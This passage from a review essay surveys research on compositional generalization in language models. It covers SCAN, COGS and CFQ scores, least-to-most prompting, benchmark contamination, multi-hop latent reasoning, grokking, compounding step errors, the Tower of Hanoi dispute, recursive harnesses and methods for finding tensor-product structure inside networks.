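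The adults in the experiment needed no special training, which Goodale and Mascarenhas take as a sign that people already think systematically. Their ability could equally come from decades of practice. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) suggests that people, too, may generalize compositionally only in domains for which evolution or earlier learning has prepared them. If so, MLC's narrowness would differ from people's only in degree. Testing this would require a domain for which an adult has had no preparation, and such a domain is hard to find.

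An earlier experiment gives some reason to doubt that practice is enough. Meta-learning on compositional tasks could teach a network to infer rules, or to exploit statistical patterns that the tasks share. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) tested these possibilities by comparing tasks built from simple rules with tasks that had similar statistics but no such rules. People did better on the tasks with rules, while the meta-trained networks did worse on them.

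## How do large language models perform on these tests?

Researchers can test a large language model on SCAN, COGS or CFQ by fine-tuning it, which means training its weights further on the benchmark's own examples, or by putting a few examples in the prompt without changing the weights. The scores depend heavily on which method they use.

### Does size help?

By 2022, larger models had done better on a wide range of language tasks. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested whether size also improves composition, using models with 60 million to 540 billion weights on COGS, CFQ and two collections of more natural requests. Except on CFQ, larger models with fine-tuning generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse.

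When models were given examples in the prompt, accuracy rose with model size but started low. The largest model, PaLM, scored about 65% on COGS's new combinations and 8% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits. A much smaller fine-tuned model beat PaLM on most of the tests.

The errors suggest that size didn't help with fine-tuning because the larger models favored patterns that were common in training. Given the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest model correctly looked up the members of the user's team. A model almost 200 times as large created an event called "Team Meeting", fitting the request into a common kind of calendar entry. When asked which river flows through a place, the same large model wrote the symbol for being located there. That symbol had followed "river" 51 times in training, while the right one had followed it four times. In 72% of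 the model's errors on this set of questions, the wrong sequence of symbols was more common in the training data than the right one.

The prompted models had more trouble with the notation. COGS uses a different notation for each of "a boy", "the boy" and "James", and mixing these up lowered PaLM's score by 29 percentage points. So a good part of its shortfall on COGS had little to do with recombination.

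### Least-to-most prompting

Another 2022 study got far better results without changing any weights. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model split each problem into easier ones and solve those in order, with every answer added to the prompt for the next. On SCAN's length split, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code scored 99.7%. The command "look around right thrice and walk twice" goes through these steps:

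1. A first prompt shows eight other commands, each with its breakdown. The model splits the new command into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice".
2. A second prompt shows 14 commands with explained translations, followed by "look right". The model answers RTURN LOOK.
3. With that answer in the prompt, the model translates "look around right" as (RTURN LOOK) × 4.
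4. "Look around right thrice" becomes (RTURN LOOK) × 4 × 3, and "walk twice" becomes WALK × 2.
5. The model receives the whole command and joins the two results. A script then writes them out as 26 actions.

The researchers supplied much of this. They chose the 14 translations to cover every rule in SCAN and explained each one, so the model had no rules to discover. The multiplication signs keep a 48-action answer short, which removes most of the difficulty with length. The model could also expand these expressions itself, with 99.7% accuracy, after a few examples. One of the eight breakdowns was for "look around right thrice and walk", which takes 25 actions under SCAN's grammar and belongs to the length split's test set. The prompt did not give that command's translation.

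Without the breakdowns, the model scored only 16.2% with the same 14 explained translations, so most of its accuracy came from them. Two other versions of GPT-3 scored 0% without the breakdowns and 76.0% and 60.7% with them, so the method also needed a capable model. Even the best model made some strange mistakes. In one command, it correctly used four repetitions for "run around right" but then produced nine in total for "run around right thrice" instead of twelve.

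I think this is good evidence that a language model can apply known rules in new combinations once someone has shown it how to break a command into parts, but weak evidence that it could have found that structure from ordinary examples, which is what SCAN originally tested.

English sentences are harder to take apart than SCAN commands, and their pieces can't always be translated separately. In CFQ, for example, the right translation of "a art director" (the dataset's own wording) depends on the rest of the question. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) dealt with this by using a series of prompts to find the clauses and phrases in each sentence. A program then picked training examples that covered as many of those phrases as possible. This method scored 99.2% on COGS and 95% on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits, where the best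 specialized system had scored under 91%.

Here too, much of the structure came from outside the model. For COGS, the researchers picked 89 examples by hand to cover the different types of verb, used a simpler notation without variables, and added any missing closing parentheses before scoring. For nested clauses, they repeatedly prompted the model to extract the outermost clause until none were left. The repetition needed for deep nesting therefore came from the harness, the program that manages the model's prompts. This matters when judging what the network itself can do, though a company that wants a working system may not care.

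### What has happened on these benchmarks since?

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (May 2026) reports the newest scores on the classic benchmarks. It used two open models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The table gives results for the larger one, Llama 3.1, after ordinary fine-tuning and after further training that rewarded correct answers.

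| Date | Model and method | SCAN, length | COGS | CFQ, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | PaLM, examples in the prompt | – | 65% | 8% |
| May 2022 | GPT-3 (code version), explained examples | 16.2% | – | – |
| May 2022 | The same, least-to-most | 99.7% | – | – |
| September 2022 | Extended least-to-most | – | 99.2% | 95% |
| May 2026 | Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 11.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
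| May 2026 | The same, with rewards | 23.4% | 82.9% | 83.9% |

On the length split, fine-tuned Llama scored well below Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network from 2018, which got 20.8%. Pretraining on large amounts of internet text apparently does little for a model that then learns SCAN from short answers and has to write long ones in one go. Training with rewards mainly improved the model's first answer. When each model could try many times, fine-tuning and training with rewards gave similar results, so the fine-tuned model could often produce the right answer but ranked a more familiar one above it.

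No leading model of 2025 or 2026 seems to have a published score on SCAN, COGS or CFQ, so the low scores in the table do not measure what current systems can do.

### GPT-4 and the language of coloured circles

There is just as little evidence about how large language models perform on the invented language that Lake and Baroni used to test MLC. In 2023 they gave GPT-4 the same 14 study examples and 10 queries that people had received.

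| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, all queries at once, shortest answers first | 58% |
| GPT-4, one query at a time | 39% |
| GPT-4, with five practice languages in the prompt | 33% |
| GPT-4, all queries at once, random order | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, shortest answers first | 27% |
| People | 80.7% |

The 58% overstates performance in one respect, because sorting the queries by the length of their answers reveals something about those lengths. The drop to 14% is more informative. The order of the examples doesn't affect what the words mean, so a system that had worked out the rules would not need them sorted.

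The test was also harsh because it left little room for a chain of thought, which later models use routinely. The prompts asked directly for the outputs, and Lake and Baroni capped each reply at 32 tokens when they asked one question at a time and at 256 when they asked all ten together.

Goodale and Mascarenhas still cited the 58% in June 2026 as a reason to doubt that broad pretraining produces systematic behaviour. A result from 2023 is weak evidence about models three years later, but nobody appears to have published a newer model's score on this task. The closest later result is on the grid puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues adapted from MLC, where general models scored under 3% in 2025. One of those models, o3-mini, was built to reason at length, but Mondorf and colleagues ran it at its lowest reasoning setting.

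### When is a combination really new?

Repeating the old tests on new models would not settle whether they generalize systematically, because of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. A language model's training data contains "jump twice" in ordinary English, and may well contain SCAN's grammar, test commands and answers. Zhou and colleagues also published their complete prompts, so a newer model could have learned from their paper how to break down SCAN commands.

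A split can keep a combination out of the examples that researchers show the model, but not out of the pretraining data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* raises the same objection in its title. The problem also seems to be growing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination worsened sharply within a month in late 2026 and had reached base models, before any later training.

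GPT-3 scored 16.2% with one prompt and 99.7% with another on the same SCAN commands, so it can't simply have memorized the answers from contaminated training data. But contamination still makes a high score by a current model on a public benchmark very hard to interpret, which may be one reason such scores are so scarce.

The simplest remedy is to invent words. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and language models the verb "blorked" from active sentences like "The ___ has always blorked the ___". They then tested whether learners knew which nouns belonged where in the passive, "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___". In one experiment, the verb's subjects were all white things and its objects were all red things. No English verb works that way, so learners could not succeed by treating "blork"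 as a synonym for a familiar verb.

People applied the pattern to passive sentences with no reliable loss of accuracy, but every language model did worse on passive sentences than on active ones. The models succeeded only when "blork" could be taken for a verb like "drink", with people as subjects and drinks as objects. The test is similar to the "jump" test, and the results suggest that these models tie grammar to the meanings of particular words more than people do. However, the largest decoder-only model tested had only 2.8 billion weights, and the models learned the verb through fine-tuning, which had also worked poorly in the earlier studies.

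Petty (2026) describes a benchmark that automatically generates new grammars with up to 500 rules, then tests models on strings that do or do not fit them. Most models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, did well with small grammars and short strings. According to The Decoder, accuracy fell sharply as the grammars became more complex and the models fell back on shortcuts. Tal Linzen, who worked on both this benchmark and COGS, said the failures show that the models' reasoning is currently limited, not that they can't reason at all.

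### Real languages that few people know

The most informative recent result uses real languages. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, secondary school students receive a few words or sentences in a language they have almost certainly never seen, and must work out the rules, explain them, and apply them to new material. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing models on the 2026 contest problems before they were published. Members of the official jury graded a few of the best systems without knowing which was which, using the same rules as for the students. Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for a gold medal.

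A year earlier, yongzx reported in *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* that GPT-5 Pro answered 8 of 98 questions from the 2025 contest correctly, and concluded that it had no chance of a medal. The two results are not directly comparable because a jury gives partial credit and awards marks for explanations. Still, Sánchez and colleagues note that earlier studies all found leading models weak at these puzzles, so the improvement looks real.

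The olympiad is harder than SCAN in one important respect, because it doesn't give contestants the rules or show them how to divide a sentence into parts. Leading models may have had some prior exposure to a few of the languages, but the researchers found that this did not significantly improve their performance.

This result warrants caution because only some of the five problems, such as those on sentence structure in Iquito and verb forms in Komnzo, are mainly about combining parts. The others concern spelling, colour terms and words for relatives. The result also comes from one of the strongest models of mid-2026. Open models did much worse, and two systems built to run on a single modest graphics chip scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

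### Too many combinations to have seen

Another approach is to draw combinations from a set too large for training to have covered. Skill-Mix, a test from 2023, asks a model for a short text on a given topic that uses several skills picked at random from a list, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument. If the list has 100 skills, there are about 75 million ways to choose five, and 100 topics raise the total to 7.5 billion. A model that can handle almost any random combination is probably combining the skills itself.

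Griffiths and colleagues argue similarly, pointing out that models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also cite a more direct measurement, in which about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2 (2019) had a grammatical structure not shared by any sentence in its training data.

This reasoning is sound but limited, because the skills in such a text can be quite independent. A metaphor and an argument can appear in neighbouring sentences without affecting each other, whereas "thrice" has to operate on whatever "around right" produces. Judging whether the text contains each skill is also less clear-cut than checking a sequence of actions.

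### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues show the model every example and ask it to write a program that produces the data, so their test doesn't need unseen combinations. In their task, four letters determine a four-by-four grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four of the 16 cells and has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible inputs.

A program that captures the structure needs eight rules, one for each value of each letter. Every rule links one letter to four cells, so its size is 1 + 4 = 5, and the total is 40. A program that just lists the 16 examples links four letters to 16 cells each time, for a total of 16 × 20 = 320. It is the same contrast as between a rule and a lookup table in the argument about aRb and bRa. Each wrong output adds 20 to the program's size *L*, and the score is

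C = 100 × (320 − *L*) / 280,

with *L* limited to the range from 40 to 320. A full set of correct rules scores 100 and a plain list scores 0. The columns show which cells each letter controls.

| Model | A row | A two-by-two block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
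| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All four versions have equally simple rules by this measure, but the scores fall sharply from left to right. A row probably helps because its cells stay adjacent when the grid is written as text. With random cells, o3-mini's programs made almost no errors but averaged 318 in size, so it was essentially copying out the examples. For the rows, GPT-4o wrote short programs that got nearly every grid wrong.

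I think this is a clever way around contamination. It also shows something that accuracy alone would miss, since o3-mini's lists were correct. But a model that writes a list may still have been able to find the rules. With only sixteen examples, copying them is a sensible way to make sure the program is correct. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores need updating too.

### How close are models to people?

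Griffiths and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the gap in compositionality between networks and people was "smaller than ever before". In their view, today's models handle a great variety of tasks, are not extremely sensitive to wording or format, and do not seem like the piecemeal minds that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. They also draw conclusions from this about symbols in human thought, and those conclusions depend partly on what is inside the networks.

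They also acknowledge failures. Misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Image generators have trouble attaching the right properties to the right objects, especially in rare combinations. The statistics of the training data can also interfere with reasoning, as they did when the fine-tuned model wrote the more common symbol after "river". People have related weaknesses. Like models, they judge the logic of an argument less well when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

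On balance, Griffiths and colleagues' conclusion looks stronger now than when they published it, because most of these failures come from models that were small or are now old, while the best result by a recent model is the olympiad score. A more sceptical reader would put more weight on the failures. GPT-4's fall from 58% to 14% when the examples were out of order is hard to explain as a mild sensitivity to format, and the "blorked" experiment found a difference from people on a very simple construction.

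A contestant can win gold at the olympiad while missing some questions, so the score doesn't show whether a model that translates one sentence correctly can also translate closely related ones, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about most. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this for MLC by changing one colour at a time. The same test would be easy to run on a current language model, using newly invented words and letting the model reason before it answers, but nobody seems to have published the results.

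## Do models fail as the number of steps grows?

Models have struggled with long problems since SCAN's length split, but they can have trouble with as few as two steps. To answer "When was Barack Obama's wife born?", a model has to work out that his wife is Michelle Obama and then recall that she was born in 1964. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

### Knowing both facts but not the answer

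Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested models on questions that require combining two facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts. If a model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 48 of those correctly, the gap is 40%. They found a gap of roughly 40% for GPT-3 models of every size.

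*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that size helps newer models up to a point. The gap fell from 72% for a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights to 39% for one with 405 billion, but the 70-billion model did as well as the largest. The reasoning model o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, although o4-mini may have used outside tools.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) made models answer multi-hop questions immediately, because writing out the intermediate step makes such questions much easier. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon).

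| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. For the two newer models, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain nothing useful, but they let the network do more computation before it answers, and they raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so there is a small chance that it sometimes reasoned without showing it.

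In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts this way. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts.

### Why the second step fails

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in a small transformer trained only on invented facts. Its training set had 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-step facts. The two-step facts used only 95% of the single facts, so the other 2,000 appeared only alone, like "jump" in SCAN.

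After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted its training data but still got fewer than 10% of new chains right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it was almost perfect on new chains made of facts it had already seen in other chains. Researchers call such late improvement grokking. On chains of the 2,000 withheld facts, the network still scored zero after 2 million training steps.

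Wang and colleagues traced what happens inside the trained network:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact (Barack's wife is Michelle).
2. The fifth of the eight layers holds the result, Michelle.
3. The upper layers look up the second fact (Michelle was born in 1964).

Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored only in the lower layers. The network therefore needs a second copy of any fact it uses as a second step. Making copies still saves space, because storing each single fact twice means storing 80,000 facts, while memorizing all the training facts separately means storing 313,600. But copying a fact that never comes second in training does not improve the network's training score, so the network never makes that copy.

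The same design succeeded with withheld facts on a task that compared two people's ages. The lower layers can look up both ages in parallel, so the network doesn't need a second copy of the facts. This is good evidence for the explanation, because both tasks combine two facts and differ mainly in whether one lookup depends on the result of the other.

The explanation also predicts that only withholding the second fact should matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their network eventually learned to handle many chains in which only the first fact was withheld, but stayed near chance whenever the second was.

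The failure also occurs with English text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For people who had never appeared in a chain of facts, the models answered up to 97% of questions about single facts but only 1% or 2% of questions like "When was X's friend born?". They reached 76% on such chained questions for people who had appeared in chains during pretraining. None of the nine ways of adding chains to the training text helped with people left out of those chains.

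Larger pretrained models have the same weakness when the facts are newly learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B (2024) could not combine two invented facts after fine-tuning on them, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Real facts probably occur in enough contexts during pretraining for a model to store them where it can use them for the second step. That would help explain why Gemini 3 Pro does so much better on real facts than these small networks do on invented ones.

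Putting the facts in the prompt removes the storage problem, but small models still struggle. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half of the simplest two-step questions correctly and lost most of that ability when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Opus 4.5 did far better in Greenblatt's tests. With tables of the relevant facts and repeated questions, it made no mistakes on two- or three-step questions and got over 75% of four-step questions right.

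### Two repairs

If models fail because upper layers cannot use information stored in lower layers, one remedy is to run the same layers more than once. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) found that a four-layer network run in a loop learned to chain withheld facts, while an ordinary eight-layer network never did. In another experiment, looped networks trained on chains of up to 12 steps could follow chains of 19 if they ran more loops at test time. Too many loops made the answers worse again, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

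Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary design and changed the data. They showed the network each single fact a second time, with a blank symbol that moved the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a chain. The network then chained the withheld facts perfectly, though it had never seen them in a chain. This worked only if the facts that did occur in chains also appeared in the new format. So transformers can avoid this failure, at least for two steps and a small invented world.

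Neither result shows that a network has learned to chain whatever facts it is given. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught new facts to looped networks that had already mastered two-step questions. The networks could use a new fact as the first step almost at once, but needed much more training to use one as the second step. A person who knows that Michelle is Barack's wife and learns when Michelle was born can say when Barack's wife was born without any practice.

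### Longer calculations

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on longer problems of three kinds: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem usually solved by dynamic programming. Dynamic programming builds an answer from the answers to smaller versions of the problem. In this third task, the model must pick numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two neighbours. For the list 4, 1, 8, 9, 6, the best choice is 4, 8 and 6, which total 18. Picking the largest number, 9, gives at most 13.

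GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and almost none with longer numbers. A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on multiplication solved almost all problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every intermediate step.

Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph in which every partial result is a node, and checked which pieces of the graph had occurred in training. Correct answers contained more of these familiar pieces than wrong ones. They concluded that the models match fragments of a calculation to fragments seen in training and join the results, without learning the general procedure. The models also often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. In 437 × 286,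 it comes from 7 × 6 = 42.

This account fits the results, but part of the evidence for it is correlational, and familiar fragments may also be easier. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests a more specific reason why a transformer might match patterns, which is that it has no general way to reuse information stored in one layer in another. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues later found that LLaMA models needed more examples to learn a combination of simple algorithms than to relearn all the algorithms from scratch, another sign of poor reuse.

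### One error in a hundred

Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors pile up over the steps of a problem, much as they do over the symbols of a long answer under exact-match scoring. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of getting *n* steps right is

*p*ⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
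|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model go about ten times as far with the same chance of success.

Data from *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) can test this formula. Each puzzle gives the relative positions of a series of objects, one pair per sentence, and the task is to find the direction from one object to another. In one experiment, the model only had to translate the sentences into logical statements, and a separate program worked out the answer. The formula closely fits Gemini 2.5 Flash's results if we assume the model translates each sentence correctly 99.3% of the time.

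| Sentences needed for the answer | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (rounded to the nearest 10%) | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Formula | 99% | 93% | 87% | 70% | 50% |

Translating a sentence does not depend on the sentences before it, so a low score on 100 sentences does not necessarily mean that the model has trouble combining them.

The formula fits badly when the model has to find the direction itself. The reasoning model o4-mini was right 99% of the time with one sentence, 83% with two, 65% with five and 52% with ten. At 99% per sentence, it should have scored 90% with ten. If every added sentence had lowered accuracy by the same proportion as the second, it should have scored about 20%. Combining two directions is clearly harder than reading one, but some mistakes don't change the answer, because an object misplaced by one square often still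 lies in the same general direction.

Checking changes the chance of finishing even more. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy per step checks each step, catches nine out of ten of its errors and tries those steps again. About one step in a thousand then stays wrong, and the model's chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Taking a majority vote among three independent attempts at each step would raise it to 97%. Both methods work only if the errors are different each time. A model that misunderstands the rules will make the same mistake in all three attempts and approve it when it checks.

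The error rate can also rise during a task. A model working on a long problem usually has all its earlier steps in the prompt, and models tend to do worse as the prompt grows, even on steps they can do in isolation.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for 5 disks and 1,023 for 10.

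Reasoning models beat ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models scored zero, these models started to write less, though they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the models had to list every move. For 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, more than would fit in the output limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves instead, several models succeeded with 15 disks. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which a small boat has to carry several pairs of people across under certain restrictions, have no solution. Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

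Both objections are right about the largest puzzles, but they don't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. The formula for accumulating errors can't explain this either, unless the model was much more likely to make a mistake at each step of the river crossing. Apple's researchers suggested that the model had seen fewer river crossing puzzles in training.

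*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated some of the tests and found partial support for each side. Even when models were allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, they began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, which is well within the output limit. But they solved solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues got language models to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Each call to a model produced one move from the current position, and the system chose each move by a vote among repeated calls. Without correction, even an error rate of one in a million would have made about two in three attempts fail. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task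 into single moves, so the models only had to follow the strategy reliably.

Stronger reasoning models can also handle more steps without help. On McPheat and colleagues' direction puzzles, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate over many more steps than the other models, though their accuracy dropped at 50 steps and approached chance at 100. At 100 steps, reasoning models often declined to answer instead of guessing. These models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of where the limit is now.

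### Making a long task look like many short ones

A harness, the program around a language model, can keep each step short. The usual harness adds every action and result to one growing prompt, so by the end of a long task the prompt is unlike anything in the model's training. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative, the recursive language model. It keeps the material outside the prompt and lets the model write code that splits the material into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of the model and combines their answers.

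For example, one task asks how many questions of each type a long document contains:

1. The main model looks at a small sample and writes a program.
2. The program divides the document into short pieces.
3. A fresh call to the model labels the questions in each piece.
4. The program adds up the labels.

A document eight times as long needs about eight times as many calls, but each call looks like the ones for the shorter document. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as locally in-distribution, meaning that each one resembles what the model saw in training, even if the whole task does not.

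Researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With a recursive harness, the model's scores on the long versions rose along with its scores on the short ones. Without the harness, the model often learned the short versions faster, but much less of its improvement carried over to the long ones. Part of the harness's advantage arose because some test documents were too long for the model's normal prompt.

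The harness also helped with new subjects. A model trained to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because the same program of comparing and ranking works for both. But training on the six short tasks helped little on eight harder benchmarks that needed other strategies, raising the average of a stronger, 27-billion-weight model by only 2.4 points.

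To get a larger gain, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study each benchmark, work out a suitable program and invent easier practice tasks that the same program would solve. The stronger model then improved by 12.4 points, from 46.1 to 58.5. This is useful engineering, but the model did not discover the programs by itself.

Their last experiment comes closest to testing the error formula. They chose 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and gave it four in a row, presenting each only after it had solved the one before. If its errors were independent, it would complete all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴). Even with two tries at each problem, it did so only 55.2% of the time. The figure rose to 77.5% after the model learned to solve one problem and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the whole system. Leftover material from earlier problems had evidently been causing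 many of the failures.

There is still little outside evidence. Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, tested whether such training makes a model apply a learned strategy where it doesn't belong. The trained model did this no more often than the original, and the one result that suggested harm varied in size with the random seed. Hurley also mentions that the helpful transfer was reproduced with a smaller model.

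### Does the network compose, or the program?

In the example of counting questions, ordinary code does the repeating and adding. A loop that works for 10 pieces also works for 10,000, so the ability to handle any length comes from the programming language, not the network. On tasks that code could solve completely, such as following links in a graph, the model also did well on longer versions with a harness that let it write code but not call copies of itself.

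However, code alone could not judge each question's type, so harnesses that didn't use fresh model calls well did poorly where this was needed. Writing the program also requires deciding how to break the problem into parts. In least-to-most prompting, people showed the model how to do this for SCAN commands. With the recursive harness, the network chooses the breakdown for each new problem, which is itself a compositional task, even if the resulting program is only a few lines long.

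The network also has to learn to make this choice. When Zhang and colleagues only advised the trained model to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy, its success on all four fell from 55.2% to 47.2%. The strategy helped only after the model had training on it.

It therefore seems fairest to credit the network with planning the composition and the program with carrying it out. People divide the work similarly when they do long multiplication on paper, and few could multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. But a person who has learned the method can usually apply it to small numbers without paper, which is a reason to keep testing networks without a harness too.

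The division between model and harness may not be permanent. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks show on a small scale how a network could handle the repetition itself. However, their networks began to lose accuracy when they looped too many times, a problem that an ordinary program loop doesn't have.

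## Do networks that generalize contain symbols?

To find out whether a network uses anything like symbols, researchers study the vectors it computes between its input and its answer. A transformer produces one vector for every token at every layer. In a language model, each vector typically has thousands of numbers, which people can't interpret just by reading them.

### Reading a network and editing it

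A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from these vectors. If a probe can predict which noun was the subject of a sentence, the vectors carry that information, but the network may not use it.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested 12 language models on inferences about adjectives and nouns. In one task, a model should accept that a red car is a red vehicle but reject the claim that a small elephant is a small animal. Probes found relevant information in all the models at above-chance rates. Yet five of the 12 had a weighted F1 score of exactly 33.33% on the task, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot establish whether the models use the information.

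An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researcher changes the part of a vector that supposedly carries the information, lets the network continue, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Tang and colleagues did this by swapping the position information for A and B inside a small meta-trained network. Changing information that the network doesn't use would have no effect on the output, and random damage would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer.

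### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

In August 2026 McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, used both kinds of evidence to test whether ordinary networks develop tensor product codes, in which each element (filler) is bound to its position (role). Their method is called DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". For a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, it works like this:

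1. The trained network's encoder turns Q M Z into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder turns that vector into Z M Q.
2. The researchers guess what the fillers and roles are. The fillers might be the letters, and the roles their positions counted from both ends of the list.
3. They train a second model, which can only produce tensor product codes, to match the network's vectors. It learns a vector for each letter and each role, plus a final step that can stretch, rotate and resize the code.
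4. They give this code to the original decoder in place of the encoder's vector, and count how often the whole output is still correct.

The method could easily fail because tensor product codes are very constrained. If the roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the codes must satisfy

code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z).

The letters Q and S cancel out, leaving V in first place. Nothing forces an ordinary network to obey such equations.

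McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With positions counted from both ends, the decoders' average accuracy was above 99% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 97.3% in the other. Codes without any information about order worked reasonably well only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

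The good results were not due to a larger number of roles. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 possible roles, while defining it by its position counted from both ends gives 21, but the neighbour-based roles always worked less well.

### Seven language models

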